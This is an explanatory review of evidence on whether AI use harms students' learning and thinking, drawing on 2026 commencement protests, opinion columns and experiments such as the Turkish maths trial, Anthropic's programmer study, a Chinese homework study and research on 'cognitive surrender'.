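Opinion writers can explain how they think AI might harm learning, which respondents to Gallup's multiple-choice questions could not. Sarangdhar describes a loss of practice, the Dartmouth columnist describes unfair competition, and Choksey describes a lecture that gave students no reason to attend. Each problem would need a different solution. Yet Sarangdhar and the Penn board could both have answered that AI built for speed is "very likely" to make learning harder, and Gallup would have counted them as agreeing.

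A written exchange can also show which objections change a person's mind. Taneja first called the inconvenience of learning "usually" just an inconvenience, but within weeks recommended reading all of *Capital*, "with difficulty". A single survey response would have recorded only one of these positions, and not why Taneja's view changed.

Only a survey can show how common these views are, because the columnists chose to write and their editors chose to print their pieces. Penn, Dartmouth and Harvard are all highly selective Ivy League universities, so the pieces leave out community colleges, most state universities and the many members of Gen Z who are not students. A third of Gallup's respondents expected AI neither to help nor to hurt their careful thinking, but newspapers favour strong opinions and seem unlikely to publish an editorial taking that position.

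### Booing at graduation ceremonies

The protests at graduation ceremonies in May 2026 involved far more people than the opinion pages, but their meaning is less clear. Besides Eric Schmidt at Arizona, graduates booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield at the University of Central Florida and the music executive Scott Borchetta at Middle Tennessee State University, according to the Associated Press report *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026). Caulfield had called AI "the next industrial revolution". The graduates cheered when she said that AI had played no part in their lives a few years earlier.

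The graduates reporters interviewed spoke mainly about jobs. Sami Wargo, who joined the booing at Marquette University in Milwaukee, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. In Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), other graduates also mentioned the environment, harm to minority communities and the enrichment of billionaires. One, Kareen Gill, said her generation had been excited at first that AI could write an essay but didn't "want that anymore". None of the graduates quoted in the two reports cited damage to their own learning. Some of the students' shouting at Arizona was about the appearance of Schmidt's name in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Appearing in the files does not imply wrongdoing.

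The crowds were not representative of all students either. 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* notes that Caulfield was addressing graduates in the arts, humanities, communication and media. Science students at Dartmouth saw more benefit in AI than arts and humanities students did, so engineering graduates might have booed less.

Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, points out that the hostility hasn't stopped students from using AI to cheat. This is hypocritical only if the same students do both. Anger about AI is most common among people who never use it, so some of those booing may have been graduates who had done their own work and watched others cheat.

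The complaint closest to the Penn editorial was about mixed messages. Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate, said her university discouraged students from using AI and penalised them for it, then invited an AI advocate to speak to them. Most of Wargo's classes had banned AI, but employers were now asking her in job advertisements to "collaborate with AI", and she said, "I don't know what that means."

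## Do students learn less when they practise with AI?

Students usually learn less when AI does their practice for them. When it explains the material or gives hints, they often learn as much as they would without it, and sometimes more. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers decide by chance who may use AI. If students chose for themselves, keen students might choose differently from tired ones, and the results would partly reflect those differences between students.

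### Why good work says little about learning

When a student does homework with a chatbot, the mark measures what the two can do together. To find out what the student has learned, a teacher has to test them on new problems of the same kind without the chatbot.

Employers can often ignore this difference because they need the finished report more than they need its writer to improve. A school, however, sets essays on *Macbeth* only so that students practise. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools to businesses and schools, makes a similar distinction in a review of research on AI in education, saying that industry first valued these tools for productivity but educators have other priorities.

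Practice works partly because it takes effort. Recalling a method makes it easier to recall again, and *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) notes that psychologists have found people remember more after testing themselves than after passive study. A failed attempt can help too, because it shows students which step they don't understand before they read the explanation. Some teachers apply this idea, known as productive failure, by having students try a problem before learning the method. *DIY productive failure* reports that this improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course, compared with a class that already had active teaching with worksheets and quizzes.

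A student can do better in practice but worse on the exam, as an invented example shows. Three students each have 20 algebra problems to practise on, and each would currently score 30% on an exam. Suppose that working on a problem adds 2 percentage points to the exam score, even if the answer is wrong, while copying a solution adds half a point.

| How the student practises | Right in practice | Score on the unaided exam |
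|---|---|---|
| Works on all 20 alone | 9 of 20 (45%) | 30 + (20 × 2) = 70% |
| Copies 15 from a chatbot, works on 5 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 30 + (5 × 2) + (15 × 0.5) = 47.5% |
| Works on all 20 with hints | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 + (20 × 2) = 70% |

The student who copies scores 40 points higher in practice than the student who works alone, but 22.5 points lower on the exam. The student who copies still improves, from 30% to 47.5%. When researchers report that AI harmed learning, they generally mean that students who used it learned less than a comparison group, not that they forgot what they already knew.

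If the student spent the time saved by copying on ten more problems without help, the exam score would rise to 67.5%, almost as high as that of the student who worked alone. If good hints made each attempt worth 2.5 points instead of 2, the student with hints would reach 80%. So the outcome depends on how much practice AI replaces and how much the student gains from the saved time or the hints.

### A school mathematics experiment from 2023

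The Penn editorial described no research on AI's harms, but researchers at the same university had already run one of the best-known experiments on the subject. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. It ran in about 50 classes in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

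Each session began with an ordinary mathematics lesson. Students then practised in one of three ways:

- with their textbook and notes only
- with GPT Base, a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT
- with GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints and hold back the answer

Afterwards everyone sat an exam on very similar problems, without laptops, books or notes. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

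During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. The GPT Base group may have scored lower because most of them asked for the answer and copied it, according to the chat logs.

The 17% is a share of the textbook group's average, not 17 marks out of 100. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely marks spread around the average, so it can be used to compare results from exams of different difficulty. If marks follow the usual bell curve, a loss of 0.19 would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 58th place. The loss is modest, but it appeared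 within a single session.

The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. The researchers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions, while GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Students who copied from GPT Base therefore often copied mistakes, and some of the harm may have come from those mistakes rather than from missed practice. The study could have separated the two causes by including a third chatbot that gave complete and correct answers.

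Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. This should reduce the harm from wrong answers, but it also makes copying more tempting. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the main result, that students learn less when they let AI do the work, but several have found that students can learn well with an ordinary chatbot.

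Students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than that group, when they had done only about as well. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. This is a reason to be cautious about Common Sense Media's finding that two thirds of teenage users say AI helps them understand their schoolwork.

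### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether adults also learn less when they use AI on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. The programmers then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

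The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. Both publications call it "17%", but this is not comparable with the 17% in the Turkish experiment, which is a share of the comparison group's average. By that measure, the programmers in the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the others. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move someone from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 77th.

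In exchange, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| What they did with AI | People | Average quiz score |
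|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may not be what raised the scores, because people chose their own approach, and curious or skilled programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison doesn't establish cause. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

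Making mistakes seems to have helped the programmers learn. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn the ideas the quiz tested before they could continue. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors.

But some of the difficulties weren't useful. In an earlier trial run, people without AI lost time on basic Python punctuation that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added hints about it before the main experiment. People who copied out the AI's code by hand also didn't score noticeably better than those who pasted it. People seem to benefit from thinking about the problem rather than merely spending longer on it.

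Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the main result goes against its commercial interest. The suggestion that the right kind of use preserves learning suits the company better, and in its article on the experiment, Anthropic points readers to the "learning modes" in its own and OpenAI's products. The experiment used an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and did not test those modes.

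### An AI tutor in Harvard physics

In the same term as the Turkish experiment, Gregory Kestin and colleagues got a very different result with an AI tutor they had built for a Harvard physics course. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial with 194 students and two lessons. In the first week, half the students attended class and half studied the same topic at home with the tutor. They swapped the following week, so each student learned one topic each way.

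Students averaged 4.4 on a test after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after a lesson in class. The researchers describe the gain with the tutor as about double the gain in class, which implies that students scored about 2.8 beforehand and gained about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Students using the tutor also took less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, and said they felt more engaged.

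Kestin's tutor had the correct solutions. It revealed them one step at a time, encouraged students to try a step before it gave the answer, and kept its replies to a few sentences. The comparison was also demanding, because students in the class worked on problems together while the instructor gave feedback, rather than listening to a conventional lecture.

However, the trial compared two whole ways of teaching. Students at home could go at their own pace and those in class could not, so some of the benefit may have come from the pace and not the AI. Good written exercises with worked solutions might have produced part of the same benefit. The researchers also supervised the home sessions over Zoom, so it is unclear how many students would use such a tutor properly late at night before a deadline. Kestin found early signs that AI tutoring helped with basic homework problems but not advanced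 ones.

### Ordinary ChatGPT in a supervised room

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes tested whether ordinary ChatGPT, rather than a specially built tutor like Kestin's, can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes each to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT, and about two thirds of that half did. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and about a week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay.

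Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56%. That is about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, or about half a question on a ten-question test. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 39th place.

Some of the AI group's advantage on the first test may not have come from learning. Students in that group were more likely to break the rules during the test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the advantage. Breaking the rules then would not directly raise their scores a week later, when the questions were new.

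The essays show the difference between performance and learning most clearly. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who had AI do the work from students who worked with it, for example by asking for explanations. Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays (by 0.54 standard deviations) than students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they had almost no advantage (0.02). Students who worked with AI gained little on the first essay but were 0.22 ahead on the second, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

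Students in the room also had few other ways to spend the session, which removed one of the main temptations of AI, which is to finish early. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes early can go out. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

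In a larger laboratory experiment, described in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study an unfamiliar topic. Studying with AI replaced some other learning activities but had no average effect on exam results. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions and did worse on the exam, but this comparison, too, is between students who chose different habits.

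Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found a mean gain of 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 43rd place. But this average is a poor forecast of AI's effect on homework, because many of the researchers tested tutors they had designed to teach, whereas a student at home is more likely to open a general chatbot.

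### Homework in Chinese schools

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's introduction cites a study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu as evidence that AI may harm learning. The study followed the ordinary homework of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for 30 months, much longer than any of these experiments. The researchers did not assign AI to anyone. They compared each student's results before and after the student began using AI with those of students who never used it.

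About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Entrance exams cover several years of material, and the full drop in those scores appeared only after about two years. By then, scores were 18% lower on college entrance exams and 24% lower on high school entrance exams.

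Strömberg and colleagues trace most of the loss to the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests they were handing it to AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

The size of the loss is hard to accept at face value. It is similar to the Turkish result in percentage terms, but it equals 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in Turkey. A loss that large would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 92nd place. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging many subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the loss larger in standard deviations, and that the loss is about half as large within a single subject. Even 0.7 standard deviations is very large for education research. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials of school programmes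 in which the median effect was 0.10.

Something else may have changed when these students took up AI. A teenager who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot for homework and stop revising in the same month. The researchers reply that the two groups had nearly identical scores beforehand and that drops this large almost never happened among non-users. They also found a similar loss on exams set for the whole county, so teachers' marking can't easily explain it. Those checks make it likely that AI did some harm, but the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. The students also reported for themselves when they started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their AI tools first, but the researchers could not see whether they did.

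### What separates harm from benefit

The clearest difference is between getting answers from AI and getting help to find them. The Turkish experiment is the strongest evidence because students were randomly assigned to the chatbot that gave hints, although that chatbot also had the correct solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, used a different design and points the same way. Mathematics help written by ChatGPT led to a learning gain of 17%, compared with under 2% for people who had no help. The Middlebury students learned more on average even with a chatbot that was free to give answers, probably because more of them used it for explanations than for drafting.

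It is less certain that students have to try a problem before they get help. Research on practice gives good reason to expect it, and Kestin built it into the Harvard tutor, but none of these experiments changed only that order. The two programmers with the highest average had AI write the code first and then worked to understand it. Perhaps a student can do the necessary thinking afterwards, though most people with a finished answer will be tempted to stop there.

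Short experiments may miss part of the harm. In China the loss was small in the first month and grew for about six months, as students got better at handing their work to AI and gaps in their knowledge built up. The Turkish students had a chatbot that already held the practice problems, so they could copy answers from the first day. The Middlebury gains lasted a week, however, and Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments in which gains from AI lasted a day or a week. No randomised trial described here followed students for a whole school year.

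It is also unclear whether the effect differs by subject. The Chinese students lost most in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). At Dartmouth, science students were the most likely to say that AI deepens their understanding, but the Chinese figures don't suggest that science is especially safe. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference by discipline, length of study or version of the model. Such comparisons split the studies into small groups, so they can easily miss real differences.

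Researchers disagree about which students are most at risk. At Middlebury, students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores gained almost nothing from AI, and Franco and colleagues also found that mainly students who were already ahead benefited. In China, high achievers lost more than others. Both findings could be true if strong students gain more from studying with AI in a supervised room and have more to lose when they stop doing their homework.

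### Does this fit the worry about AI built for speed?

Gallup's respondents saw AI as "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", and in several of these studies students learned less when AI saved them time. Among the Chinese students, those who rushed their homework lost the most. At Middlebury, students who had AI do the work spent 8% less time on the task than those who worked with it, and their gains faded more. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes another working paper from June 2026, titled "Faster Completion, Less Learning".

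Working slowly doesn't guarantee learning, however. The programmers who kept asking AI to fix their code took the longest of the six groups, at 31 minutes, and got the lowest scores. They skipped the part of the work that would have taught them something.

Gallup's wording also attributes the effect to how a company designs its software. The Turkish experiment partly supports this, since different instructions led to different exam results. But the programmers all had the same assistant and the Middlebury students all had the same ChatGPT, and results in both groups varied with how people used it. The Walton Family Foundation's paraphrase, "relying on AI to complete tasks faster", therefore fits the evidence better than the question Gallup asked. Gallup's own summary, that "using AI tools" will make learning harder, fits worst, because the average effect in randomised trials is a small gain.

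The prediction that learning will become harder "in the future" has a plausible explanation. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students who skip practice now may also absorb later lessons less well, because new material builds on old. For example, a student who never really learned fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a chatbot's help.

When Contractor and Reyes asked students to explain in their own words how AI affects learning, 54% of the answers they analysed included the point that it depends on how people use it. Gallup's four answer options did not include that view. Among the same students, those who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their own score on the later test by 25 percentage points, about five times the actual average gain of 5 points. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 4 points.

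## Does AI use weaken careful thinking, new ideas or the grasp of facts?

People question an answer less when AI supplies it, and they tend to remember less of what AI has prepared for them. The evidence that they still think less carefully after they stop using AI is much weaker, and there is almost no evidence that they lose the ability to come up with their own ideas. Gallup's respondents were about equally worried about AI's effect on careful thinking, new ideas and the grasp of facts.

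Careful thinking is harder to test than algebra. *AI与人* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* feature on AI and critical thinking. Researchers don't agree on what critical thinking is, and the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner argues that it depends on the subject. A neurologist who judges evidence about the brain well may judge evidence about the heart badly. Testing students with logic puzzles may therefore reveal little about how they would judge a news story.

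### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as a shopping list, calculator or satnav. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, trace the habit to people's general tendency to avoid mental effort whenever they can get a plausible answer without it.

An accountant who adds up a column with a spreadsheet loses nothing important, but a child learning to add loses the practice. AI raises a further concern because it can take over parts of a task that older tools left to the user. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the working paper on mathematics practice mentioned earlier, makes this argument by comparing chatbots with calculators. A student using a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can do both that and the arithmetic.

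### Do heavy users think less carefully?

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in generative AI, their routine use of it, and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on what they did and didn't understand, wanting to know why something works, and critical thinking, which the researchers defined as openness to other views and scepticism about evidence.

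Students who trusted AI more also used it more, and those who used it more reported less of all three habits. The link was strongest for reflection (−0.66 standard deviations), followed by critical thinking (−0.41) and the need to understand (−0.21). The model predicts that a student one standard deviation above average in AI use, which means using it more than about 84% of the others, would rank about 66th in a class of 100 for critical thinking and 75th for reflection.

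Students who enjoyed technology, took risks with it and felt confident using computers were more likely to show this pattern, and experience with AI did not protect them. This suggests that people will not learn good habits simply by using AI for longer.

The survey can't show that AI caused the difference. Students who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, or a heavy workload may lead students both to reflect less and to use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues sometimes refer to "effects", but they acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time shows "associations rather than causation".

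Their statistical model doesn't solve this problem. The researchers assumed in advance that AI use influences thinking, and the software estimated how strong each link was. In the simplest case, with two measures, the standardised coefficient is just the correlation between them, so it would be the same if the researchers had assumed that thinking influences AI use.

Another difficulty is that students described how carefully they think, but nobody tested them. A heavy AI user who feels guilty about taking shortcuts may judge themselves harshly, and a careless thinker who never uses AI may notice nothing wrong. Self-assessments can be very wrong. In a study of young students in the Philippines, which Zhang cites from *Nature*, 63% were confident they could spot fake news, but only 26% could do so accurately.

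Other surveys have found similar patterns. Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people linked AI use to weaker critical thinking, most strongly among younger users, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper that reviews this research and proposes a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use. Zhang reports that in a survey of more than 8,000 students worldwide, about 20% of those who used AI said they found it harder to solve problems without it. These results make it more likely that the association is real, but they don't show which causes which.

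### What people do with a wrong answer

Experiments offer firmer evidence of cause. Shaw and Nave, two researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), appears to be the first research to apply the term "cognitive surrender" to AI use. The term means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces the person's own intuition and deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person hands over a particular task but keeps control of the reasoning.

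Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Shaw and Nave add a "System 3", reasoning done by AI outside the brain. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as a third mode of human cognition, but readers who think of AI as just another tool can still use the results.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A randomly chosen third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

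| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, and its answer was right | 71.0% |
| AI available, but its answer was wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the AI chat opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone (77% against 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

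The 80% figure overstates how much thinking the AI displaced. The AI's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. A better measure is the rise in errors from 54.2% without AI to 68.5% with a faulty AI, about 14 points across all the puzzles. If the AI affected only the people who opened the chat, the rise among them was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still large.

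Following the AI was also a reasonable strategy for getting answers right. People with access averaged about 51% correct overall, compared with 45.8% for those without, although the AI was wrong about half the time. If *p* is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, the break-even point is:

31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × *p* = 45.8, so *p* ≈ 0.36

On these puzzles, then, an assistant that was right only 40% of the time would still have raised the average score.

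People checked the AI's answers more when they had incentives and immediate feedback. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without these incentives. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

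The experiments measured what people did while AI was available, so they can't show whether people's own reasoning got worse. But in the second and third experiments, everyone also faced one puzzle without AI, at a random point in the series. Participants who had no time limit or payment solved 47% and 42% of these puzzles, about the same as the 46% among people in the first experiment who never had AI. This rough comparison gives no sign of an immediate loss, though it is between different groups, and some people met the puzzle before they had used the AI.

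Outside a laboratory, students may not choose tools that make them check. Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in China, found that some students disliked AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning. Zhang reports that these tools took more time and that the students preferred direct answers from ChatGPT.

### The MIT essay-writing study

The best-known study of what effects remain after people stop using AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. In it, 54 people wrote essays over several months. In the first three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

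The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp sensors, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and measured how closely the signals from different areas were connected. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In the fourth session, people who had previously used ChatGPT still showed reduced connections in two frequency bands. The researchers call the suspected long-term harm "cognitive debt".

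Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the idea and the dataset but doubt many of the conclusions. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 positive results by chance. They say they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues found the description too vague to check.

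The other measures may have more ordinary explanations. People who had a chatbot write part of an essay may feel less ownership because they wrote less of it. Quoting a sentence word for word is also a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. Weaker connections in the brain could reflect lower motivation or shifting attention instead of less thinking.

Evidence for a lasting effect depends on the fourth session, the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part, divided between two groups, and they wrote about topics they had covered before, so practice may have affected the results. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted its essays more accurately.

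Some coverage ignored these limits. JLW Newsletter said that AI does its damage when people turn to it first, but may support thinking if they use it after working on the material themselves. An inconsistent result from 18 people can't support that claim, though working on the material first may still be good advice. Thomas Nygren of Uppsala University in Sweden also encourages students to form their own view before asking AI, so that its answer doesn't lead them.

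In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, MIT researchers Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists covering their study not to write that AI makes people "dumber" or causes "brain damage", and said peer review had only just begun. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists were also warning against reading too much into a small experiment.

### What MIT concluded about "cognitive surrender"

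The term "cognitive surrender" reached a wide audience in September 2026, when newspapers reported that MIT had warned of it. They were describing MIT (2026), a report dated 13 August that a committee of professors, students and staff wrote after about five months of work. The report is separate from the Media Lab's essay study.

The committee concluded that "many uses of AI deprive students of the opportunity to learn". It saw "early signals" that relying too much on chatbots weakens critical thinking, memory, confidence and mastery of a subject. It used the term "cognitive surrender" when discussing students who fall back on AI "at the first hint of struggle". Shaw and Nave's definition instead concerns accepting an answer without scrutiny. A student who gives up early may still check the chatbot's reply carefully.

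The committee collected its own evidence through surveys and listening sessions, not tests of learning. Its survey drew 1,632 responses, a response rate of 12%. When asked about concerns, 163 people wrote in one of their own, and 79 of these concerns were about learning and cognitive development. In an earlier survey by MIT's student newspaper, 90% of undergraduates were somewhat or very concerned about relying too much on AI. These figures are good evidence that people at MIT share Gen Z's worry, but not that the worry is correct.

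The Straits Times headline *An MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender'* (2026), which ran on a reprinted New York Times story, is therefore too strong. The committee wrote that getting the right answer from a chatbot "can" trigger surrender, and it did not estimate how often this happens.

According to The Straits Times, many university leaders who favour AI want it in the curriculum because they consider it essential to their institutions' future relevance and because it speeds up research. Ohio State University requires students in every major to become fluent in AI. These claims about what graduates will need could be true even if careless use can harm learning. The Star, which ran the same story, described university leaders as "all over the map" on how to respond.

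The committee agrees with these leaders on many points. It wants AI literacy taught throughout students' degrees and rejects a single rule for all courses. It also recommends more oral exams, portfolios and conversations about work done outside class. It warns against relying heavily on timed exams in class, because students would have less reason to put effort into long problem sets. In a letter, *AI and education*, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, backed the committee's call for action and wrote that AI would test the university's commitment to its educational ideal.

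Sarofian-Butin (2026), in *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did*, thinks the alarm rests on a mistaken view of the past. National tests had shown for decades that few American students read and write proficiently, and well before ChatGPT, researchers were complaining that college students learned very little. On this view, AI exposed poor teaching of critical thinking rather than causing the problem. That is a fair reason not to blame AI for every weak essay, but students who already think poorly can still get worse, and Sarofian-Butin accepts that AI sped up a "disengagement spiral" in the author's own classroom.

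### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's ideas and still leave a group with fewer different ones, because many people are putting similar questions to similar systems. An invented example shows why this matters. Ten students each propose a science project, and a judge scores the proposals out of 10. Without AI, they come up with ten different ideas that score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With AI, the average rises to 6, but the class has only three distinct ideas. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best idea in the class can be expected to score:

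- without AI: 5 + (1.54 × 2) ≈ 8.1
- with AI: 6 + (0.85 × 2) ≈ 7.7

The best of ten independent ideas typically exceeds the average by 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of three by 0.85. With AI, the typical student has a better project, but the best project the class can enter in a competition is slightly worse.

In research at Wharton, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found that AI raised the quality of ideas but that only 6% of them were unique, according to JLW Newsletter. That figure probably depends heavily on the task and on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. The newsletter overstated the MIT essay study, so its summary of the Wharton research deserves some caution.

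People's ideas can be alike even without AI. In the MIT essay study, essays resembled one another in wording and topics within each of the three groups, including the one that used no tools. A study of similarity among AI users therefore needs a comparison group that did the same task without AI.

A larger experiment, published in August 2026, looked at both quality and originality. Researchers at Bocconi University in Italy and economists at OpenAI tested more than 1,000 students on a realistic university assignment. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports that access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning both improved students' work. ChatGPT helped students make up for a lack of expertise, and the training provided a benefit that ChatGPT did not. If that result holds elsewhere, students who have AI still benefit from lessons in how to reason.

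OpenAI has an interest in a favourable result. More importantly for Gen Z's worry, the experiment measured work that students produced with ChatGPT, while Gallup asked about new ideas that people have on their own. None of the experiments described here tested people's unaided ideas after a period of using AI.

It's still plausible that people lose some practice. Someone who asks AI for ten ideas and picks one is practising choosing ideas more than inventing them. According to Worldcrunch, office workers in a Microsoft study reported that chatbots shifted their effort from gathering information to verifying it. Choudhuri and colleagues add that workers with more confidence in AI put less creativity and critical thinking into their tasks. These findings are self-reported, as are those from the teenagers who told Common Sense Media that they come up with fewer of their own ideas.

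### How accurate are the answers?

The third skill in Gallup's survey was searching for accurate information. AI could harm it by giving people false answers or by leaving them with less knowledge. These possibilities need separate evidence, because people could get correct answers every time and might still remember nothing.

Old error rates are a poor guide to how accurate AI is now. Worldcrunch cites a rate of 33% for OpenAI's o3 model, from a report the company released in April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, and error rates also depend on how hard the test questions are. By August 2026, the MIT committee judged that AI could produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses. Credible solutions can still contain mistakes, which the committee did not count, but its judgment suggests an error rate well below 33%.

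Many people at MIT remained sceptical. In a spring 2026 survey with about 8,200 respondents, 39% considered AI unreliable and 21% considered it reliable. But undergraduates seemed more worried about depending on AI than about its errors. In the student newspaper's survey, 67% were very concerned about relying too much on AI and 45% about inaccurate answers.

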